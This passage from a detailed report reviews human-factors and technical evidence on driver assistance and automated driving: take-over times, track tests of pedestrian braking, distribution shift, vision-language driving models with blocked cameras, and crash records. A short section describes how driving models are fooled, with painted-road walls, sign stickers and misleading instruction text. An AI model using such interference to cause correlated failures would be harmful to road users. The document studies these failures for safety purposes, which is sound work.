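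Laboratory work on tasks such as process control and guiding drones moderately supports the conundrum. Across 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, more automation generally went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match) and worse performance after a breakdown, when people had to work by hand (−0.34). The loss was greatest where the automation went beyond informing people and chose the action for them, although very few experiments tested this. In a car, that is roughly the step from a collision warning to a function that steers. Most participants were students, and several experiments found no loss, so the pattern is a tendency and is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in traffic.

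### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), who worked for Volvo Cars, wanted to know how to keep drivers ready to act when the automation is very good but not perfect. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, they tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Their most important result concerns 76 of the drivers. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later studied the video recordings of these 76 in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

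Each of the 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car along a rural road near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was simulating the automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing an obstacle about 60 metres ahead, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The XC90 did not brake or give a warning. The researchers had told every driver beforehand that the system had limits and had given objects in the lane as an example. 60 of the drivers had also received classroom training on this.

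The drivers also got reminders if they looked away too long or too often, and 30 of them had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it.

This was a hard test. A car braking from 70 km/h at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop, which leaves 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to notice the obstacle, decide and reach the pedal. Steering round it allows a little longer. All 76 drivers used the automation, so the crash count does not show how many would have hit the bag in an ordinary car.

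Among the 76 drivers, Pipkorn and colleagues found that those who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how quickly they responded, but their trust in the automation did. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

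Victor and colleagues conclude that readiness depends on understanding that one has to act, and that looking at the threat is not enough. The interviews support this less firmly than one might think from the 95% figure. Drivers answered after the event, and someone who has just hit a bag has an obvious reason to say the car should have dealt with it. Of the drivers who avoided the obstacle, 74% also said they had expected the car to intervene or had been unsure whether it would. The videos are better evidence because they show late reactions regardless of what drivers say.

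Where drivers looked earlier in the drive also mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues report a further analysis of the half hour before the obstacle appeared, in which 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road. Others had stared fixedly ahead or had been slow to respond to reminders. A driver who is watching the road in the last three seconds can still be badly prepared because of the previous thirty minutes.

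### Take-over time at 100 km/h

Most experiments measure take-over time, which runs from a warning or a critical event to the moment the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds overall and 3.61 seconds in test conditions where drivers were holding a device such as a phone.

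A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second, so it travels about 76 metres in the average take-over time and 100 metres in the longer one. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 55 metres to stop.

| Take-over time | Distance before the driver acts | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 s (average in urgent situations) | 63 m | 118 m |
| 2.72 s (average overall) | 76 m | 131 m |
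| 3.61 s (average with a handheld device) | 100 m | 155 m |
| 6 s (a hypothetical slow individual) | 167 m | 222 m |

If a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond stops just short of an obstacle, one who takes 3.61 seconds hits it at about 67 km/h.

Zhang and colleagues used the average time of each test group, but Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer. Collisions come from these outliers. Groups with slower averages also varied more from person to person, so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

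Practice also made people faster, and they took back control a full second sooner the second time than the first. This suggests that training could help, but it also means that an experiment with several take-overs per person will underestimate the time needed by a driver who has to take over once in three years. Take-over time doesn't measure how well the driver takes over, since a driver can brake hard after two seconds without having checked whether a lorry is close behind. According to earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully, and ten seconds is probably adequate.

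Other features of the experiments exaggerate the delay. The longest average, 19.8 seconds, came from a test with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. Drivers took 3.95 seconds on average when the situation was not urgent and 2.25 seconds when it was, so part of the apparent slowness is a sensible use of the time available. The average was 2.14 seconds with partial automation, where the driver is supposed to be watching, and 2.80 seconds at higher levels of automation. Supervising seems to keep drivers somewhat readier, though the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

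Only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars, and in most of the others a signal prompted the driver to take over. People responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal, although few experiments compared them. A driver supervising partial automation often gets no signal at all, because the software has not detected the problem. The Gothenburg track experiment with the garbage bag resembles that situation more closely than most of the 129 studies do.

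### Seeing in time but acting late

If automation frees drivers from steering, they might use the spare attention to spot hazards sooner. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested this with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person drove through a city at 30 miles per hour four times, manually and with hands-off automation, each by day and after dark. Pedestrians walked towards the road from either side, and oncoming cars signalled a turn across the driver's path. Half of these events became dangerous.

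Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers generally spotted hazards equally early with and without automation. In one of the six types of event, in which a pedestrian approached from the left and stopped at the kerb, they looked about half a second sooner with automation. But with automation they acted later in all three dangerous events, by 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. When a pedestrian stepped out from the left, for example, people driving by hand had typically begun to brake or steer about 0.6 seconds before the danger arose, while people supervising the automation began about 0.4 seconds after.

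At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 metres during that delay. The average driver still had room to stop, but with a smaller safety margin. Supervising drivers were also less likely to react to pedestrians who then stayed on the kerb. Those reactions turned out to be unnecessary, but careful drivers slow down for a pedestrian who might step out so that they have more time to respond if one does.

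Victor and colleagues' explanation, mistaken expectations, cannot account for the whole delay in the Leeds result. Lee and colleagues had told participants that the system could not detect any hazard, and participants saw it do nothing in one event after another, so they are very unlikely to have been waiting for it to brake. Part of the delay may be mechanical, since someone who is already steering only has to adjust, while a supervisor has to bring hands and feet back to the controls. Lee and colleagues also suggest that taking people out of the steering task breaks the close link between what they see and how they move.

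The experiment was only a mild test of vigilance, because something happened about once a minute for nine minutes, too often for drivers to grow bored. On a quiet motorway, where an hour may pass without a hazard, drivers might not even look in time.

### Less work, or the same amount

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, nearly half of them on real roads. It found no overall difference in mental workload between manual driving and partial automation, which makers present as a relief for the driver. The standardised difference was 0.04, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. A 2014 pooled analysis of older studies did find lower workload in automated than in manual driving, but it relied on drivers' own reports and included few tests of partial automation.

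The average combines measures that gave somewhat different results. When people had a second task both with and without automation, they reported a clearly lower workload with it, but drivers using automation reacted slightly more slowly to test signals such as a light or a vibration. Researchers normally take slow reactions to mean that a driver is busy, but Vasta and Biondi note that a driver with too little to do may also react slowly. One study in their review found that only drivers with experience of such systems reported a lower workload. Automation may therefore reduce workload for owners even though the reduction is hard to detect in volunteers on a first drive.

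Eye movements changed more clearly. Drivers looked away from the road more with partial automation, by about half a standard deviation, and the effect did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Some of this is harmless or even useful, since drivers glanced more at the instrument panel and a supervisor has to check whether the system is on. But they also looked more at things unrelated to driving.

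The evidence on side activities such as texting is weaker. Drivers using automation did many more of them in simulators, but the increase on real roads was small and statistically insignificant. The simulator figure comes from only three groups of drivers, and Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies showing no effect on side activities had gone unpublished. A short session on a real road may also understate the problem, because people tend to be careful with an unfamiliar system.

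Assistance can help drivers react when they can sense what it is doing. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, often notice a developing conflict in good time, probably because they feel their own car begin to brake. This fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. The garbage bag was dangerous because the car's behaviour did not change as it approached the bag.

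### A month in the same car

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) examined how drivers behave once the novelty of these systems wears off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, ran the trial jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty volunteers did their everyday driving in either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. The researchers counted how often drivers handled a phone or other electronics, or took their hands off the wheel.

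IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports little or no difference in disengagement at first between driving with automation and without it. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Cruise control alone had a smaller effect. Drivers who had got used to the lane centring were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually, according to Reagan, quoted in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

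The change over time is the most valuable part of this result because it undermines any reassurance from the short road tests, in which drivers barely changed their habits. The figure of 12 should be treated with more caution. Only ten people drove the car with Pilot Assist, and drivers seldom take both hands off the wheel in an ordinary car, so a modest amount of hands-off driving produces a large ratio. Hands-off driving is also a doubtful measure of danger, since requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel changed so little on the Gothenburg track. Drivers probably used Pilot Assist on easy roads, where glancing at a phone would be both more tempting and less risky.

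*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to three groups of drivers, again over four weeks. IIHS describes 29 volunteers who drove Volvo S90s, and concludes from this study and a companion one that not all drivers pay the close attention that partial automation requires.

None of these trials tests Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. Someone who has driven for twenty years will not forget how to brake in a month. The concern is with people who learn to drive in cars with partial automation and never get much practice without it. Bainbridge had the same concern about industry, where the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators and relied on skills that their successors would not have.

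### What attention reminders achieve

Carmakers monitor drivers to try to keep them ready to take over. Some systems sense small forces on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally switch the assistance off. These systems can measure outward signs of attention but not whether the driver understands what is about to happen.

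Bainbridge observed that plant managers made operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nudging a steering wheel to satisfy a monitor takes even less thought. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study based on interviews with users of Tesla's driving automation, one driver recalls forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the function off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally turning the automation off. For these drivers, responding to the monitor had become a separate task from watching the road.

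IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* states its conclusion in its title. A driver who learns exactly how long to wait before touching the wheel will trigger fewer alarms, so the company's records will show an improvement even if the driver is no more attentive.

Reminders may still help prevent crashes. Every driver in the Gothenburg experiment with the bag received them, so nobody knows how many more would have crashed without them. A driver looking at a phone when an obstacle appears may not see it in time to avoid it, and reminders do get drivers to look back at the road. The evidence on keeping hands on the wheel is mixed. Pipkorn and colleagues found no benefit from requiring it, but Lee and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures with their hands on the wheel.

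Reminders could also test whether a driver is still ready to take over. Slow responses to them were one sign that a driver would later hit the obstacle, so a car could react to a growing delay by slowing down or ending the assistance before anything goes wrong. This would work only until drivers learned to answer the reminder quickly and go back to what they were doing.

The evidence so far suggests that reminders make drivers look attentive more reliably than they make them ready to act. Victor and colleagues concluded from this that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge, for instance by having the driver share the steering the whole time. Sharing the steering keeps drivers in practice but removes much of the comfort that people buy the feature for. If the automation does not rely on the driver,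 the car's own sensors and software have to detect the bag.

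## Track tests and benchmarks: where sensing and driving software stops working

To avoid a garbage bag without help from the driver, a car must detect the bag, recognise it as something to avoid, and brake or steer in time. Engineers can test these steps, for example, by sending a dummy across a dark track or covering part of a recorded image.

### From sensor signal to braking

A camera records light from the sun, street lamps or the car's own headlights. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes to find an object's distance and speed, even in the dark. But its picture has little detail, and a person returns a much weaker echo than a car. Lidar uses laser pulses in a similar way. It works in the dark and measures shapes precisely, but fog, heavy rain and spray scatter the pulses. Most cars with emergency braking use cameras, often with radar, and many driverless taxis add lidar.

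Software then searches the signals for objects, classifies each one (as a pedestrian or a parked car, say) and tracks it between images to estimate where it is heading. From this it calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. According to AAA (2024), the American motorists' association, an onboard computer applies the brakes when the risk meets certain criteria.

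Different conditions cause problems at different steps. Darkness, glare and rain degrade the camera image. Even when the image is clear, the software can fail to recognize a person in unusual clothing. It can also miss an unfamiliar object whose outline is plain in the lidar data, or detect a vehicle correctly and still plan to drive into it.

Driving software has little time to react to an obstacle. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 metres every second, and with the hardest braking, about 1 g, it needs a little over 6 metres to stop. The brakes must therefore be fully on at least 0.6 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle.

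### Pedestrian dummies after dark

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests of four cars on a closed track in California. A robotic platform carried an adult-sized dummy across the road at walking pace, timed so that a car travelling at 40 km/h would hit it with the middle of its bumper. At night the cars used low beams, with no street lighting. When AAA ran the same night test in 2019 with earlier versions of the same four models, none of them braked or gave a warning.

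| Runs in which the car avoided the dummy | Night, 2019 | Night, 2025 | Night, 2025, high-visibility clothing | Day, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

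This is a large improvement in six years, but the cars behind the 60% average differed widely. The Camry began to brake about 13 metres from the dummy at night, much as it did by day. The Accord began to brake at about 11.5 metres in daylight, but at night it braked at between 6 and 10 metres or not at all. The Malibu began to brake at almost the same distance in two of its night runs, 8.8 and 8.9 metres. It stopped 1.2 metres short of the dummy in one run, but in the other it braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h.

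The Tesla's results depended partly on the driver. AAA's test drivers lifted off the accelerator within half a second of a warning, which slows a Tesla even without the brakes because the motor recovers energy. In the daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the emergency brakes never came on. The car slowed at no more than 0.2 g, too gently to stop in the distance available, so in the three runs without a collision the dummy must have moved clear, with about 20 centimetres to spare. In the other two runs, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. A driver looking at a phone might not have lifted off the accelerator, but the emergency brakes might then have come on.

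Five runs per condition are also very few. A car that fails one time in five still has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five runs. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence, AAA would need about 300 runs without a failure.

Other tests also suggest that the technology is improving. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the highest rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. For its 2026 awards, IIHS required better pedestrian crash avoidance for its top award, and 45 vehicles had already earned that award when the institute announced the new rules. The award also depends on factors such as how well a car protects passengers in the back seat, so the count is only a rough guide to braking at night. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* reports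 that 2024 models were nearly twice as likely as older models to avoid a forward collision at up to 35 miles per hour.

AAA's pedestrian tests ran at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), but more than 80% of American pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 happened on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) or more, according to Streetsblog USA (2025). In one night run, the Accord began to brake 8.9 metres from the dummy and stopped with 1.1 metres to spare. Had it been travelling at 35 miles per hour and started braking at the same distance, it would have hit the dummy at 30 km/h or more. A faster car can compensate by braking from further away, but only if its software has already detected the pedestrian.

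### Reflective clothing

Bright or reflective clothing can make pedestrians easier for drivers to see. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) investigated for IIHS whether it also helps automatic braking. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips at the joints. Such strips show how the limbs are moving, which makes a walking figure very easy for people to recognise. Kidd and Spivey also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level that American highway authorities recommend at crossings.

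The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Honda never slowed down for a dummy in the jacket or the strips, even under street lighting in which it braked for one in black or white clothing. The Mazda cut its speed by 84% on average for a dummy in black under the brightest lighting, but did not slow at all for one with strips. Better street lighting helped only in some conditions. High beams, which Kidd and Spivey tried only with black clothing, helped both the Honda and the Mazda.

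Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips caused two of the cars to fail, an example of opacity. They suggest the software may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human form. They conclude that either the sensors are inadequate or the detection software is "too brittle" to handle variations in how pedestrians look. The Subaru's record shows that a carmaker can avoid the problem with technology already on sale.

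Road workers usually wear reflective strips on brightly coloured fabric, which might preserve the human outline better than strips on black. AAA tested this kind of clothing and got mixed results. The Malibu and the Tesla did slightly better than with ordinary clothing, but the Accord, which had responded in three of five night runs with ordinary clothing, hit the dummy at full speed every time without a warning. If the clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve, so the Accord result is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the CR-V, another Honda, also failed with reflective clothing. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, called it "untenable" that protective clothing may make people harder for cars to recognise.

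The clothing results also affect how to interpret the improvement since 2019. Testing organisations use standard dummies, and Kidd and Spivey suspect that this encourages makers to design narrowly for them. That would be a small example of the tuning in Carlson and Doyle's forest, with protection concentrated where designers expect a test. Changing the dummy's clothes is a simple way to check. The Camry and the Forester passed, so they can evidently detect more than a dummy in its usual clothes.

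### Familiar roads with one thing changed

Trained software works best in situations that resemble its training examples. A distribution shift is a difference, in kind or frequency, between those examples and the situations the software encounters in use. It causes trouble because training reinforces any pattern that leads to the right action in the examples, even one that has little to do with the reason for the action. If every set of roadworks in the training data has a warning sign, software that changes lanes whenever there is a sign scores as well as software that changes lanes because the road is blocked. They behave differently only when the sign is missing and the first program fails to change lanes.

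*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. It used 100 pairs of short routes with the same road and traffic, but one route in each pair contained something that CARLA does not normally include, such as an animal crossing the street or a car parked at an odd angle. Across seven trained driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8%. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, successfully completed 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the changed ones. The changed routes were passable, since a rule-based program successfully completed 95.3% of them, compared with 97.0% of the familiar ones. The researchers had adapted this program to the new scenes, and it received the exact position of every object from the simulator.

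Individual failures show that the software can fail even when the sensors work. TransFuser++ did not detect some large obstacles that appeared clearly in its lidar data. At a fully blocked road, it detected a vehicle correctly but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0, a model that received perfect information about the positions of objects instead of interpreting images, scored 100 on ordinary roadworks but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. SimLingo, which can describe its actions in words, often named a car or cyclist that did not exist when it came up behind people walking in the road, and it collided in 87% of those cases.

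Other abilities carried over well. The four strongest models lost an average of only 7% of their combined score in scenes where they had to slow down or stop for a pedestrian, vehicle or sign with a changed appearance. They lost 54% in scenes that required a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. In unfamiliar situations they tended to keep following the lane, although stopping would often have been safer.

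These results are evidence against the idea that protection is a fixed total. The models that did better on familiar routes generally did better on the changed ones too. TCP, an older and simpler model, scored 39% on familiar routes and 31% on changed ones, while SimLingo scored 79% and 55%. Some of the progress on familiar routes seems to carry over, but not all of it, since the gap is 8 percentage points for TCP and 24 for SimLingo. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

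The 22.8% drop is probably a poor estimate for commercial driverless taxis. Most of the tested models had learned to drive from CARLA's small stock of objects and situations, while taxi companies collect data from real streets. The researchers also chose changes they expected to be difficult. They argue that handling such scenes in a simulator is necessary for handling the real world, but not sufficient.

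### What software outputs when the image is missing

Some recent driving software builds on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A vision-language-action model also produces a path for the car. One such model, AutoVLA, outputs the car's next ten positions, covering five seconds. Its standard output includes no separate signal that a camera is blocked, for example by mud. If part of the image is missing, the model can still output a complete and plausible plan.

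*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on questions about traffic scenes, such as whether a particular vehicle was turning, using clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image and completely black ones. On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Random guessing would have scored about 33%. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model could combine these clues with general knowledge of traffic to guess the answer. Not all the models did so well with black images. The larger version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

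People answered 93.3% of the same type of question correctly with clean images, and their accuracy dropped markedly when the images were damaged. GPT-4o's score stayed level because its correct answers depended so little on the image, so the stable score is not evidence of robustness. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for many kinds of damage. Models rarely raised the problem unprompted, but with this hint they sometimes answered that they could not tell. That answer lowers a test score but is safer than a confident guess.

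These models were from 2024 and were answering questions, not driving. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested newer models that plan a path. They took recordings from Singapore and Boston in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was in the car's way, and added a dark blur over about a third of the front camera's image, like dirt on the lens. The blur covered the hazard in one version and the opposite side of the image in the other.

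AutoVLA's plans led to a collision in 16.1% of scenes with clean images, 16.9% with the blur off to the side and 20.9% with the hazard covered. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. The rates are high even with clean images, probably in part because each plan runs for five seconds without correction, whereas a real car would keep replanning. Among the plans that led to a collision only when the blur covered the hazard, 92% took the car further than the clean-image plan did, by 5.4 metres on average. The model therefore responded to a covered pedestrian much as it would to an empty road, whereas a sensible driver would slow down if they couldn't see through part of the windscreen.

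Another model, Qwen-Drive, did slow down when the blur covered the hazard, and by day its collision rate hardly changed. On recordings made at night it slowed less, and covering the hazard instead of the far side raised its collision rate by 9 percentage points. Artificial fog over the whole image raised its rate by 8.7 points in the first set of scenes but not in a second set of 599, so the fog result may not generalize. Brief disturbances did little harm. AutoVLA, which uses four images, had a collision rate of 20.9% when glare covered the hazard in all four, but 16.6% when glare affected only the latest image and the earlier ones still showed the hazard.

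Performance can also collapse suddenly as an image gets worse. In one scene from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a driving model's score fell gradually from 94 to 86 as the researchers increased the blur. With slightly more blur, the model planned a path off the road. A second model stayed above 91 throughout. The researchers selected this scene because it shows the contrast, so it doesn't indicate how common such collapses are.

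### Deliberate interference

People can also cause such failures on purpose. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving models with a wall across the road that had a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models failed every time. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. A human driver might be fooled briefly at a distance, but would probably notice that the scene did not change as the car approached. The models also hit a plain brick version of the wall, so the picture only partly explains the failures.

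Altered signs caused less trouble. When the researchers covered parts of stop signs with stickers or snow, three of the four models behaved as before, but the fourth, SimLingo, committed more stopping offences because it stopped too far from the line. Flashing lights can also disturb a camera by making its exposure alternate between too bright and too dark. *RoboDriveVLM*, an earlier benchmark described in *Lost in Fog* (2026), found that misleading text in a model's instructions could disrupt the path it planned.

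Human drivers are also vulnerable to sabotage, since anyone can steal a stop sign or shine a laser at a windscreen. But a trick that works on one car will probably work on every car with the same sensors and software, so interference could cause correlated failures. None of these tests measures how often anyone would attempt it.

### How often cars meet these limits

A test that finds a failure shows where the operating envelope ends. The risk on the road also depends on how often cars reach that limit. If $c$ stands for the conditions of an encounter with a pedestrian, such as the light, the speed and the clothing, the overall chance that the car misses the pedestrian is

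$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_c P(c) \times P(\text{miss} \mid c)$$

Track tests estimate the second factor for a few conditions and leave the first unknown. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly argues that, for AI in general, a benchmark average measures capability, and that a count of failures can be converted to a rate only if the exposure, such as the distance driven, is also recorded. It adds that such evidence holds only for the version tested, so a software update can make a track result obsolete.

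A failure that barely changes the average miss rate can be very serious for a small group of people. Suppose a car misses 10% of pedestrians in ordinary clothing at night and every pedestrian in reflective clothing, and one pedestrian in 200 wears reflective clothing. The overall miss rate is 10.45%, only slightly above 10%, but for a road worker who wears reflective clothing every night, it is 100%.

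Kidd and Spivey note that darkness also makes it harder for human drivers to detect pedestrians and to recognise them as people. Neither they nor AAA put human drivers through the same trials, so a 60% success rate can't show whether the cars are better or worse than people. Emergency braking is also a backup that matters only when the driver has failed to react. If a driver misses 5% of pedestrians and the car misses 40%, together they miss 2%, provided that their failures are independent.

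Darkness makes it doubtful that the driver and the car miss pedestrians independently. Suppose that half of the pedestrians wear dark clothes, and that the driver misses 9% of them and the car 70%. Of the other half, the driver misses 1% and the car 10%. The averages are still 5% and 40%, but the share of pedestrians missed by both rises from 2% to 3.2%. The car then helps least when the driver most needs it. This fits the crash data that Kidd and Spivey cite, in which pedestrian emergency braking brought no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night.

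Reflective clothing makes pedestrians easiest for drivers to see, but it causes some cars to fail to detect them. An attentive driver makes up for most of these failures, but one who has come to rely on the car may not, and pedestrians cannot tell which kind of driver is coming.

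## Crash records: how assisted and driverless cars compare with human drivers

Track tests don't show the number of people that assisted and driverless cars injure in a year, or the number that human drivers would have injured instead. Researchers need crash records to find out, and these records are also the main evidence that automation makes everyday driving safer.

### Emergency braking

The largest dataset on driver assistance comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, pool their records. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, with police crash reports from 16 states.

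The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares the number of crashes a function is meant to prevent with the number of control crashes, which the function should not affect. The control crashes serve as a substitute for distance driven. Suppose cars without emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times. Emergency braking then appears to prevent 49% of these collisions.

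Cars with emergency braking had an estimated 49.1% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead, and 55.3% fewer in which someone suffered a moderate or worse injury. The reduction in all such crashes rose from 44% with older versions of the technology to 53% with newer ones. An earlier study by PARTS, a partnership run by MITRE, found a similar rise, from 46% to 52%, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*.

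PARTS knew which cars had left the factory with emergency braking but not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so the benefit of using it may be somewhat larger than measured. But cautious people may be more likely to pay for emergency braking and less likely to hit the car in front, which would make it look more effective than it is. Neither problem is likely to explain an effect this large.

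Pedestrian emergency braking did much less. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%. The estimated reduction for fatal and serious injuries was 10.0%, but there were too few of these crashes for a firm result. Darkness probably explains part of the gap, since Jessica Cicchino found no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night in a 2022 analysis for IIHS. The PARTS data also include many cars from the same years as the four models AAA tested, which never braked for a dummy in the dark.

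Even weak emergency braking can prevent some crashes, as long as drivers don't come to rely on it.

### Partial automation

Partial automation changes the driver's role, and its safety record is much less impressive. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. According to IIHS, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus brought no statistically significant reduction in claims beyond that from the car's other safety functions.

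Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had lower insurance losses, but HLDI warned that it may be premature to credit lane centring. Earlier lane-departure functions had not consistently reduced claims, so there was little reason to expect a large benefit from a function that steers. Nissan had also always sold its adaptive cruise control with lane departure prevention, so their effects are hard to separate.

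Insurance claims do not show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on. Suppose drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, and a tenth of all claims come from crashes during those miles. Even if the automation prevented a quarter of those crashes, total claims would fall by only 2.5%, which would be easy to miss.

Cicchino therefore compared police-reported crashes of the same BMW and Nissan models on different types of road. If partial automation prevents crashes, the benefit should appear on motorways, where drivers use it, and mostly disappear on slow streets. IIHS concluded from this work and HLDI's that there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

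The newer PARTS data are consistent with that conclusion. Cars with lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back into its lane, had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which they left the road, and 9.2% fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries. For cars that also had lane centring, which steers continuously, the reductions were 4.4% and 10.6%. Lane centring therefore added no clear benefit, though the data again did not record when drivers were using it.

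These records also show no clear rise in crashes, although the driver experiments might suggest one. Partial automation may prevent about as many lapses as it causes, or drivers may use it mostly where crashes are rare. Neither dataset can distinguish between these explanations.

Tesla, the best-known seller of partial automation, does not belong to PARTS. It publishes its own crash figures for assisted driving, but outside researchers lack the detailed mileage data they would need to compare crash rates for similar roads and drivers.

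### Counting the same crashes on both sides

Researchers have to compare driverless taxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers, because there are no otherwise identical cars without the technology. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. But human drivers often report nothing, even when someone is hurt.

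Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled this problem in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, by reading the companies' reports for July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a person driving or were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

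The study calculated rates only for the driverless taxi company Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 372 incidents that met the study's other conditions, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Waymo's cars crash almost twice as often as human drivers.

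Of the 372 incidents, 64 passed the reasonable-person test, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The human rate is based on about 900,000 drivers involved in crashes over 222 billion miles, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's rate.

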